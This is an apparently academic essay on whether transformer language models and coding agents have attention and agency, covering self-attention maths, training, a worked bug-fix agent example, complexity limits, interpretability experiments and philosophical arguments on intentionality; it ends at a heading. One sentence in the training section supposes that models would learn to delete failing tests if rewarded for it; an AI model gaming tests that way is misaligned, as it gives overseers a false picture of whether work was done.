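*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network for translating between languages. Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence word by word, and the best of them also used an operation called attention to draw on distant words. The transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word processing. We need to know what this operation does to judge whether it is attention in the psychological sense.

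### Queries, keys and values

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The original English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A table assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original). The formula for attention ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each token's vector to represent the token's position in the text.

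From each token's vector, the model computes three shorter vectors by multiplying it by three matrices, whose entries come from training. These are the token's query, key and value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The value is the information that the second token contributes. In "river bank", for example, a high score between the query of "bank" and the key of "river" would bring information about rivers into the vector for "bank". Because the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, this is called self-attention. The formula is:

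Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of a key. *QK*ᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Softmax turns each row of these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √*d* because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. They suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where small changes to the matrices make almost no difference to its output, which slows down training.

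Suppose that *d* is 2 and that the third token in a text has the query (1, 0).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Dot product with the query | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Divided by √2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| *e* to that power | 4.11 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Weight | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Value | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1), or about (0.86, 0.42). Token 1 has the most influence because its key matches the query best. Token 2 still contributes, even though its score is zero, because softmax gives every token a positive weight, however small.

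A model that generates text also needs a causal mask, which prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the query (1, 0) belonged to token 2 instead, the mask would remove token 3. The remaining weights would rise to 0.80 and 0.20, and the output would be (0.80, 0.20).

### From one operation to a language model

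A single weighted average can blur information that should stay separate. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. They found that the trained heads had learned different tasks, and that many seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. The model joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

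Attention and the feed-forward network together make up a layer. The model adds each component's output to that component's input, so a layer revises a token's vector rather than replacing it. The original transformer had a six-layer encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which wrote the translation. Language models such as the GPT family use only a decoder.

The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, often at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the model. The model's parameters (the numbers in its matrices) stay the same throughout. Programs usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, but these follow from the text, so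 the text determines everything that carries over from one pass to the next.

### Training

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training, which starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token at every position in a very large collection of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so the model can make predictions for every position in a document in a single pass.

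Developers then fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good answers, including examples of following instructions. After that, they train it to produce the kinds of answers people prefer, often through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable.

The reward can also come from success at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or getting a program to pass its tests. Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a program, and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. A common algorithm called GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, giving 0.75 for the successful attempt and -0.25 for each of the others. Leaving aside some scaling, it uses these differences as weights when it makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and the tokens of the other three less probable.

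Reinforcement learning on tasks matters for agency because it connects the model's actions to their results. In pretraining, the model's output has no consequences, because the next word in a document is the same whatever the model predicts. A model with only this training might continue a bug report with a repair, but it might just as well add a second customer's complaint, since bug reports often continue that way. In task training, the model's output determines whether the program works, and that result determines how the model's parameters change. Plaat and colleagues cite a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Task training fits this definition fairly well, since models would have become more likely to delete failing tests if doing so had earned the reward.

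However, the parameters adapt only during training, so the finished model may not meet the definition. Being trained with a reward also doesn't show that the model represents a goal. In Dung's terms, a model that runs the tests after every edit may be acting from habit, because running them was rewarded during training. A finished model can still respond to the results of its actions within a task if something adds those results to the text it reads.

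### One turn of an agent

The scaffold does this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the construction as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where an LLM is a large language model and "harness" is another word for the scaffold.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A developer passes the customer's complaint to a coding agent and asks it to fix the program. The scaffold assembles a text containing general instructions, a description of the available tools (reading, searching and editing files, and running the tests) and the developer's request. It then runs the model on this text.

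The model generates a few sentences of reasoning that the delivery charge is probably set in a certain file, then a request, in a fixed format, to read that file. The model can only produce tokens, so it cannot open the file itself. The scaffold recognises the request, opens the file and adds its contents to the text, which completes one turn.

On the second turn, the model's input includes the complaint, its own earlier reasoning and a line of code that makes delivery free if the total is greater than 50. The model generates a comment that this excludes orders of exactly £50, and a request to change "greater than" to "at least". On the third turn, it requests a test run. One test fails because the basket page has its own copy of the rule and still shows a delivery charge. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model requests a search for other copies. Once it has corrected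 the second copy and all the tests pass, it generates a closing message without a tool request, and the scaffold ends the loop.

The repair was in a sense persistent and well planned, but the model's parameters did not change between the complaint and the repair, and the agent looked for a second copy because an error message pointed to one. As with the path of Simon's ant, the agent's behavior depended a good deal on its environment. The scaffold also did more than carry out the model's actions. According to van Duijn and colleagues, it constructs the prompts, processes the answers and manages the system's state. In a long task, this can include selecting which parts of the history the model receives, so it is not obvious whether the agent is the model or the model together with its scaffold.

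### What a single pass cannot compute

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) illustrates the resulting limitation with a shell game, in which someone swaps five objects around and the player has to say where they end up. A person watching updates one mental picture of the objects after each swap. A transformer that must answer immediately receives all the swaps at once, and attention cannot combine them in a way that is fully sensitive to their order. It could apply one swap per layer, but a long enough game would need more layers than the transformer has.

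Complexity theory makes this more precise by classifying problems by the resources they require. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length *n*. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can take any number of inputs. The shell game is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer can solve shell games of every length in one pass. Complexity theorists generally believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it.

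The limit changes if the model can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can record where the objects are after each swap and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much these steps add to what a transformer can compute.

| Number of written steps | What transformers can compute |
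|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log *n*, which is a small gain if it is one at all |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can compute, including the shell game |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

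The last two rows rest on a proof that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. It assumes a slightly idealised transformer in which, for example, each head spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for transformers with finite numerical precision, which can use written steps to solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

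He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a trained transformer can still do once its written steps are removed. They proved that its accuracy falls to the best that any fixed-depth circuit could achieve on the task, however the model was trained. They tested this on small transformers with a version of the shell game that has 60 possible answers, so that guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. Models that had learned to write out each intermediate result were always right on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Reinforcement learning did not prevent this drop. On sequences of 32 moves, models trained with it were right 71% to 80% of the time with their steps and at most 1.9% of the time without them.

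Deeper networks can follow more moves before reaching this limit. Without writing out steps, a two-layer network could follow about 8 moves, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Leading models have dozens of layers, so they might manage a fairly long chain of dependent steps in a single pass if training had taught them to use their depth that way.

The results from larger models are harder to interpret. Given the same puzzle in words, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was right 62% of the time for four moves when it could write out its reasoning, and at most 3% when it could not. But a two-layer network managed much longer sequences than four moves, and the Qwen models did just as badly on an easier puzzle that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. Their failure therefore seems to come from what they had learned, and is not good evidence for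 the theorem. Beyond eight moves, no model in this test got more than 7.5% right, even with its full reasoning.

When He and colleagues removed the reasoning, the models' scores on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the written steps help the models solve the problems. The steps still may not accurately explain why a model answered as it did, and the theorems do not require them to.

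### What the theorems mean for agency

The theorems limit a single pass, and an agent makes thousands, so they do not show that a transformer cannot keep track of a changing situation and therefore cannot be an agent. If a coding agent needs the value of a variable after 10,000 swaps, it can write down the value after each swap or, more sensibly, run the program and read off the answer, in which case an ordinary computer does the tracking. In the delivery example, the agent never had to work out the state of the shop's program from a history of its own edits, because the test results repeatedly showed what was still wrong.

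A transformer's computational power doesn't show that it is an agent, either. With enough written steps, a transformer can compute anything in P, but so can a laptop with enough memory, and that doesn't make the laptop an agent. The theorems are about which functions a system can compute. On a realist reading of the standard theory, agency also depends on whether the right beliefs and desires cause what the system does.

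The theorems do restrict where deliberation can take place. If weighing a promise against a new request takes a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, a transformer cannot do all of it in one pass. It has to spread the steps over many passes and store the intermediate results in the text it writes. But no one has shown that practical deliberation is serial in this sense. The hungry man in Bello and Bridewell's sandwich example has only a few questions to settle, and the theorems do not rule out a model settling that many before it writes a word.

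### How much of a 2026 model is attention

The theorems about a single pass concern transformers that move information between tokens only through attention. Many recent models also use other mechanisms or replace attention entirely, mainly because the number of comparisons between queries and keys grows with the square of the text's length, and the store of keys and values grows with every token. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes linear attention as summarising the history in a state of fixed size instead.

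The simplest form of linear attention leaves out the softmax. It multiplies each value by its key to get a small grid of numbers, then adds the grids together. For the three tokens in the earlier example, the sum has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying it by the query (1, 0) gives (3, 1). A fourth token would change the four numbers in the sum without adding more. This saves a lot of memory, but the model can no longer look up an individual token. In Merrill and colleagues' Olmo Hybrid, the state of such a layer takes up about 1 mebibyte, while an ordinary multi-head attention layer of comparable size would need 512 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens.

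Hybrid models combine the two. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 model releases with a documented design. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to 22 September). These figures overstate the move away from attention, because Tan and colleagues also count a model as a hybrid if it combines two kinds of attention, such as attention to the whole text and attention to nearby tokens only.

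Their comparison of eleven high-performing models with publicly available weights is more informative. All eleven can still retrieve individual earlier tokens through some form of attention. Judging by Tan and colleagues' layer descriptions, five also have layers with a fixed-size state. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B have three such layers for every attention layer, while K2-Horizon uses full attention throughout. The comparison does not cover closed models, so it does not show how much the leading ones use fixed-size-state layers.

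Hybrids can also escape some of the limits on a single pass. Merrill and colleagues proved that a model with both kinds of layer can follow a series of swaps and then use the result to look up an item in a long list. Neither attention nor a fixed-size state can do this alone, at least if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. The proof depends on a small change to the update rule that lets a layer swap two stored items. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, two earlier hybrids, left this change out, so a hybrid may still be unable to track a long series of swaps in a single pass. But an argument about agency based on how self-attention works would apply directly to only a quarter of the layers that carry information between tokens in models like Kimi K3.

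## Whether a transformer's attention is the kind that agency needs

Self-attention resembles psychological attention in that it gives some pieces of information more weight than others. Bello and Bridewell's six requirements for a rich capacity for attention are one way to test how much further the resemblance goes. Their article does not discuss transformers, so applying the requirements to them extends Bello and Bridewell's view, and the result depends on how one reads each requirement.

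### Limiting and selective

Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so a head never ignores anything completely, but that doesn't rule out selection. In *From Cognition to Computation*, Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) list selectivity among the similarities between human and transformer attention. They also describe the psychologist Anne Treisman's proposal that people weaken unattended information rather than filter it out. If she was right, a head treats a token with a tiny weight much as a person at a party treats a conversation in the background.

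How sharply an attention head selects depends on the scores and on the length of the text. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and each of 100 irrelevant tokens has a score of 0. Since *e*⁵ is about 148, the relevant token gets 148 / (148 + 100), or about 60% of the weight. Among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the same score gives it only 1.5%, and it would need a score of about 9.6 to receive 60%. Irrelevant tokens can therefore outweigh a relevant one by number alone. This doesn't show that trained models fail on long texts, because they can learn to produce bigger gaps between scores and have many heads.

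Self-attention is harder to describe as *limiting*. Zhao and colleagues point out that human attention copes with a shortage of capacity, whereas a transformer with enough computing power can process its whole input in parallel. A person who follows one of two voices misses most of the other, but a transformer can use different heads for different voices. For action, the limit that matters is on the transformer's output. However much the model takes in, it has to settle on one next token, and an agent built on it has to settle on what to do next. This is Wu's many-many problem again, and a transformer faces it even if its heads leave nothing out.

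### Turning inward, and being steered or captured

The next two requirements are that attention can turn inward as well as outward, and that it can be both captured and intentionally directed. Zhao and colleagues say that goals direct human attention from the top down, while striking stimuli such as loud noises capture it from the bottom up. They argue that a transformer has only one of these directions, because training fixes how the weights depend on the input. But a goal can be part of the input. If a prompt begins with a question, the queries and keys of all the later tokens can depend on that question.

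Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide evidence that this happens. They work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the vectors of each layer. Nudging a vector in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token, either at once or later in the text. To find the directions, they computed a matrix for each layer ℓ:

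*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a vector by this matrix estimates that vector's contribution to the final vectors, and the model's usual last step turns the result into a ranking of words. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, even if it doesn't in the current text.

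In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top-ranked word across a range of layers was "orange". When they told it to calculate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. This is a fair example of processing directed at something other than the text the model was producing.

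They then varied the instruction. Without one, the target concept almost never appeared in the readouts. An instruction to think about it made it appear in a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. An instruction to ignore it had a much weaker effect, but the concept still appeared more than it did without an instruction. People have the same trouble when someone tells them not to think of a white bear. Merely mentioning the concept could prime it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, which looks like a form of capture. However, these experiments measured what was active inside the model, not how often an irrelevant passage would cause it to make mistakes on a real task.

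The best evidence against Zhao and colleagues' one-directional picture comes from a comparison in which changing only the question before a passage changed the readouts. When asked what the next word would be, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. When it was asked what *part of speech* the next word would be, words related to "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the passage.

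All these instructions came from the experimenters, so the experiments do not test whether a model can direct its attention without being told to, as people can. The use of instructions is not by itself a serious reason to doubt that a model controls its attention, because people in attention experiments also listen to whichever voice the psychologist names, and we don't conclude that they lack control.

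### Bias and integration

A transformer's attention easily meets two requirements, if we allow that any of the transformer's processing is mental. Attention should bias mental processing asymmetrically, and an attention head does this whenever it gives tokens unequal weights. Attention should also help integrate mental processing, and self-attention is how information moves between tokens. Zhao and colleagues count this use of context as a second similarity with people, who recognise a loaf of bread faster in a kitchen than on a beach.

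Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different processes inside a model can draw on one shared representation. They replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" throughout a band of layers, and the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement made the answer that fit the new concept the most probable one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is decent evidence of integration, but integration is easy to achieve. The original transformer, which only translated, also combined information from a whole sentence.

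### Conscious access

The sixth requirement is that attention helps to give the agent conscious access to information. An agent has conscious access to information, in the functional sense, if it can reason with the information, report it and act on it. This definition leaves open whether the agent also experiences anything. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all of them.

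Gurnee and colleagues claim that the concepts their lens picks out function much like the contents of such a workspace. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

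The model could do other things without this workspace. Gurnee and colleagues showed it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" internally. The model reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The workspace was also small. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions were active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. So a transformer may have a limited capacity after all, in its intermediate layers rather than its softmax weights.

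Bello and Bridewell wanted access mainly so that an agent could consult its norms. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in its readouts in those situations, and deleting them largely undid the improvement. This is a little like the honest woman in the sandwich shop, who can state her norm if asked and acts on it when nobody asks. But having an active representation of honesty is much less than weighing honesty against another norm, or deciding to break it.

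Bello and Bridewell also held that an agent must represent its alternatives to choose between them. In another experiment, the model had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it "happy" and switch if the outcome had made it "sad". The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only words for the appropriate one were strongly active. Replacing them with words for the other strategy reversed the choice. The readouts show an option the model had already selected, so they don't show that it compared two options.

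Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and they do not claim that a transformer has the architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and its workspace passes information forward from earlier layers to later ones instead of circulating it. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their queries. The study therefore had some informed scrutiny before it appeared.

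The lens is defined by effects on the model's output, which builds in some connection with verbal report, so the experiments on reasoning are stronger evidence for a workspace. The sixth requirement is that *attention* helps to make information accessible. The experiments show that some information is accessible, but not that attention helps to make it so. Those in which the model is told to concentrate on something come closest to showing this, but they don't establish what part the attention heads play.

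### What the agent reads and writes

A coding agent also selects information through observable actions. It opens one file and not another, searches for a phrase, makes a note, and returns to something it read earlier. If such a system controls its attention at all, there is a good case that it does so through these actions and not through the attention weights inside a head.

Bello and Bridewell themselves describe people controlling what they perceive by acting. Turning your head changes what you see, and putting on headphones changes what you hear. A model does something similar when it opens a file. Within a single pass, it can't change how a given text produces attention weights, but what it writes affects what it will process next.

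Suppose an agent reads a long log file and then learns from a failed test that the fault involves time zones. Because of the causal mask, the test result can't change the vectors the model has already computed for the log, although later tokens can still attend to those vectors with new queries. If the agent opens the log again, the second copy comes after the test result, so the model can use that result when processing every line.

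Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's written steps also hold what its internal workspace would otherwise have to carry. They removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. This impaired its answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

The scaffold makes some of the selections in such a system. For example, it may delete the oldest part of the history whenever the text gets too long, and the model has no control over that. The case also rests mostly on how these systems are built. The mathematics result concerns a model working alone, so it doesn't show that agents with tools direct their reading well.

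### Is it only more token prediction?

A sceptic cannot rule out control just because a model's request to open a file is a string of probable tokens. A person's decision to reread a page also consists of simpler events in her brain, none of which is a decision. A better objection is that the model may have learned to write what people write when they notice themselves drifting, without anything in it tracking whether it has drifted.

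McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and mathematical topics and, while it answered, kept adding the direction for an unrelated concept to its internal vectors. In one case, they asked it how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was mostly about probability, with a stray reference to optics. A separate model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

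Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, and four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. When the prompt also included an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic, the rate of successful recovery rose to 14.8%.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of the off-topic answers into fresh runs without steering and let the model continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Its own off-topic words were therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model didn't need to detect the disturbance inside itself.

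It is harder to explain why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself, because the steering continued. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of the model's text under steering in three conditions. The average score was 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 for what it wrote after correcting itself. On-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the corrective wording, which could be especially useful context, or from an internal mechanism that the correction triggers. The second possibility has some support, since switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it.

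A restart may still show control of attention, even though the sceptic is right that it is not evidence of an inner monitor. A lecturer who drifts into an anecdote and returns to his subject may also have noticed the digression only because he heard himself. If control of attention lies partly in what a system writes and reads back, then correcting course after reading its own text is an instance of that control, though this happened in very few responses.

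Another result from McKenzie and colleagues better supports the sceptic. When they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction, it started again more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed. So a model can learn the phrases of self-correction without getting better at it, and we should judge its control by whether it gets back to the task, not by how often it writes "wait". The experiment is also limited evidence about attention, because the researchers disturbed the model's internal vectors rather than editing its attention heads or putting distracting material in the prompt.

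### A model of one's own attention

A thermostat affects what it will process next when it turns on the heating, so having that effect can't be enough for control of attention. Bello and Bridewell also require knowledge that can be used to predict what attention will do, such as a dieter's knowledge that doughnuts will tempt her.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory suggests what such knowledge might look like. People have a rough internal model of their body, which helps them move it. According to the theory, the brain likewise keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and uses it to predict and help control what it attends to. The model represents things like where attention is directed and what is likely to follow, but leaves out the details of how attention works. Graziano thinks that conscious experience depends on this model, and that people also use it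 to work out what others are attending to.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, built an attention schema into small image-classifying networks with transformer attention. A typical task was to tell golf balls from garbage trucks. The networks with a schema had an extra module that predicted the network's final attention pattern and could set some of its attention scores to zero. Their training gave a weight of 0.95 to classifying the image correctly and 0.05 to predicting their own attention.

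In the first experiment, Farrell and colleagues recorded attention patterns from some networks and scrambled half of the patterns. They then retrained the final layers of other networks to distinguish the real patterns from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

| | Patterns from networks with a schema | Patterns from networks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by networks with a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
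| Judged by networks without one | 70.6% | 52.8% |

Networks with a schema were better judges, but the larger effect was that their own attention was easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict one's attention makes it more regular. Their design doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. Only the patterns from networks with a schema already had some scores set to zero, and the zeros alone may have made scrambling easier to spot. In a second experiment, the schema gave no advantage in learning a new image task, which counts against the idea that a more complex network is better at everything. But this result doesn't separate the effect of predicting attention from the effect of the zeros. Separating them would require networks that can set scores to zero but never learn to predict the scores.

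In the third experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together without knowing which pixels the other was about to choose. On each turn both received the reward

*R* = 0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*)

where *n* is the number of newly coloured pixels and *m* the number that both had chosen. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs, and 1.76 for pairs without one. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner with the schema was easier to predict. It could also be that a partner who colours little is easy to avoid.

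These experiments are mostly about understanding and cooperating with others. They offer less support for the idea that a schema helps an agent control its *own* attention, since the networks with a schema were no better at classifying images. Farrell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a schema did help a network steer a spotlight of visual attention, but those networks used other kinds of attention. Also, a schema that researchers design into a small vision network is no evidence that a language model has acquired one.

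Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, claim that the largest models have developed the ability to monitor and adjust their attention. They support this by citing *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), in which Keenan Pepper and colleagues trained small add-on modules to describe a model's internal vectors without changing the model's own parameters. The steering experiments, on which Pepper also worked, fit the claim better, but they don't establish it either, because reading off-topic text was enough to produce the restarts.

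More suggestively, the readouts from the model that copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits included "thinking", "imagine" and "focused" as well as "orange", as if the model represented what it was doing as well as what it was concentrating on. These words might only echo the instruction. Normandale and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish the two explanations by finding a candidate self-model inside the network, changing it, and checking whether the model's priorities and reports both shift in predictable ways. If deleting the representation of "focused" also weakened the representation of "orange", the model would be using something like an attention schema to keep concentrating on oranges.

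## Whether a system's beliefs, reasons and choices are its own

Even if a language model represented its own attention and used that representation to stay on task, some philosophers would deny that it was an agent, because its internal states might be about things such as oranges only for the people who study them. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and philosophers call it *derived* when it depends on outside interpreters. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that transformer-based systems have only derived intentionality, and that this is one reason we can't hold them morally responsible.

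### Keshet's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can justify, revise or give up.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality*, which means having states that are about things for the agent itself, and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
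4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet illustrates the two kinds of intentionality with a person and a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in a yard is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C on a freezing day is broken rather than mistaken. Its number is about the temperature only because people read it that way.

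To support the first step, Keshet notes that we blame a man who deliberately deceives someone but not a man who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. However, we also blame a father who forgets to collect his daughter from school, even though forgetting her doesn't express a commitment. The first step is consistent with this example if responsibility requires only that the father *can* make commitments and answer for them.

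For the second step, Keshet points out that a woman who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed to and can later recognise whether she kept it. Companies pose a difficulty for this argument. A company can sign a contract, break it and apologise, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts suitably organised groups as agents in their own right. Yet few people think that a contract means anything to a company beyond what it means to its staff. Keshet could answer that a company gets its intentionality from its members, and that a language model has no members.

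The third step is unnecessary, since the conclusion follows without it. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and most of the replies are about that step.

Even if every step of Keshet's argument is right, its conclusion is only about moral responsibility, and an agent can lack that, as a cat does. To conclude that transformers aren't agents, Keshet could add the premise that all agents bear commitments, but this would mean that cats and small children aren't agents either. The premise is more plausible if it covers only agency that is human-level in kind, which Bello and Bridewell also say requires commitment.

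A more direct argument starts from the standard theory, which on a realist reading requires agents to have beliefs and desires. If beliefs and desires must be about things for the system itself, then a system with only derived intentionality has none, so it never acts intentionally. The claim about intrinsic intentionality therefore matters much more for agency in general than the claims about responsibility do.

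### The Chinese room and the dictionary

Keshet draws on two older arguments for this claim. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who reads no Chinese but has an English manual for turning Chinese questions into suitable Chinese answers. People outside his room take him for a fluent speaker, although the characters mean nothing to him. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks. Critics replied that the man, manual and notes might together understand Chinese even if the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the manual and still not understand Chinese.

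Searle's Chinese room argument applies to every computer program, not just transformers. If he is right, no computer understands anything just by running a program, so the details of softmax and sampling don't matter. If he is wrong, Keshet needs another reason to deny that a transformer's symbols mean anything to it. Keshet says there is no evidence of comprehension, but this is weak support unless we know what such evidence would look like.

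The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, offers a more specific reason. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would only go from one meaningless string to another. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to things through perception and action. Keshet argues that a model trained only on text has no such connections, because its tokens relate only to other tokens.

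Many current models also process images or sound. Keshet answers that their grounding is limited, since they sometimes describe objects that aren't in a picture, apparently because they rely more on text than on the image. But people also misperceive things, and such errors suggest that the models' grounding is unreliable, not that they have none.

A coding agent is connected to its surroundings in another way, through its actions. When it requests a test run, the tests run, and the result affects what it does next. So its word "test" is linked to tests without a human reader in between, even if its word "dog" has no similar link to dogs. In the delivery example, the agent proceeded as if one correction would be enough, and changed course when a test failed. This is closer to being mistaken than anything a thermometer does. Keshet could still say that the mistake meant nothing to the agent,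 but he doesn't explain how we could find out whether it did.

### What a mapping leaves open

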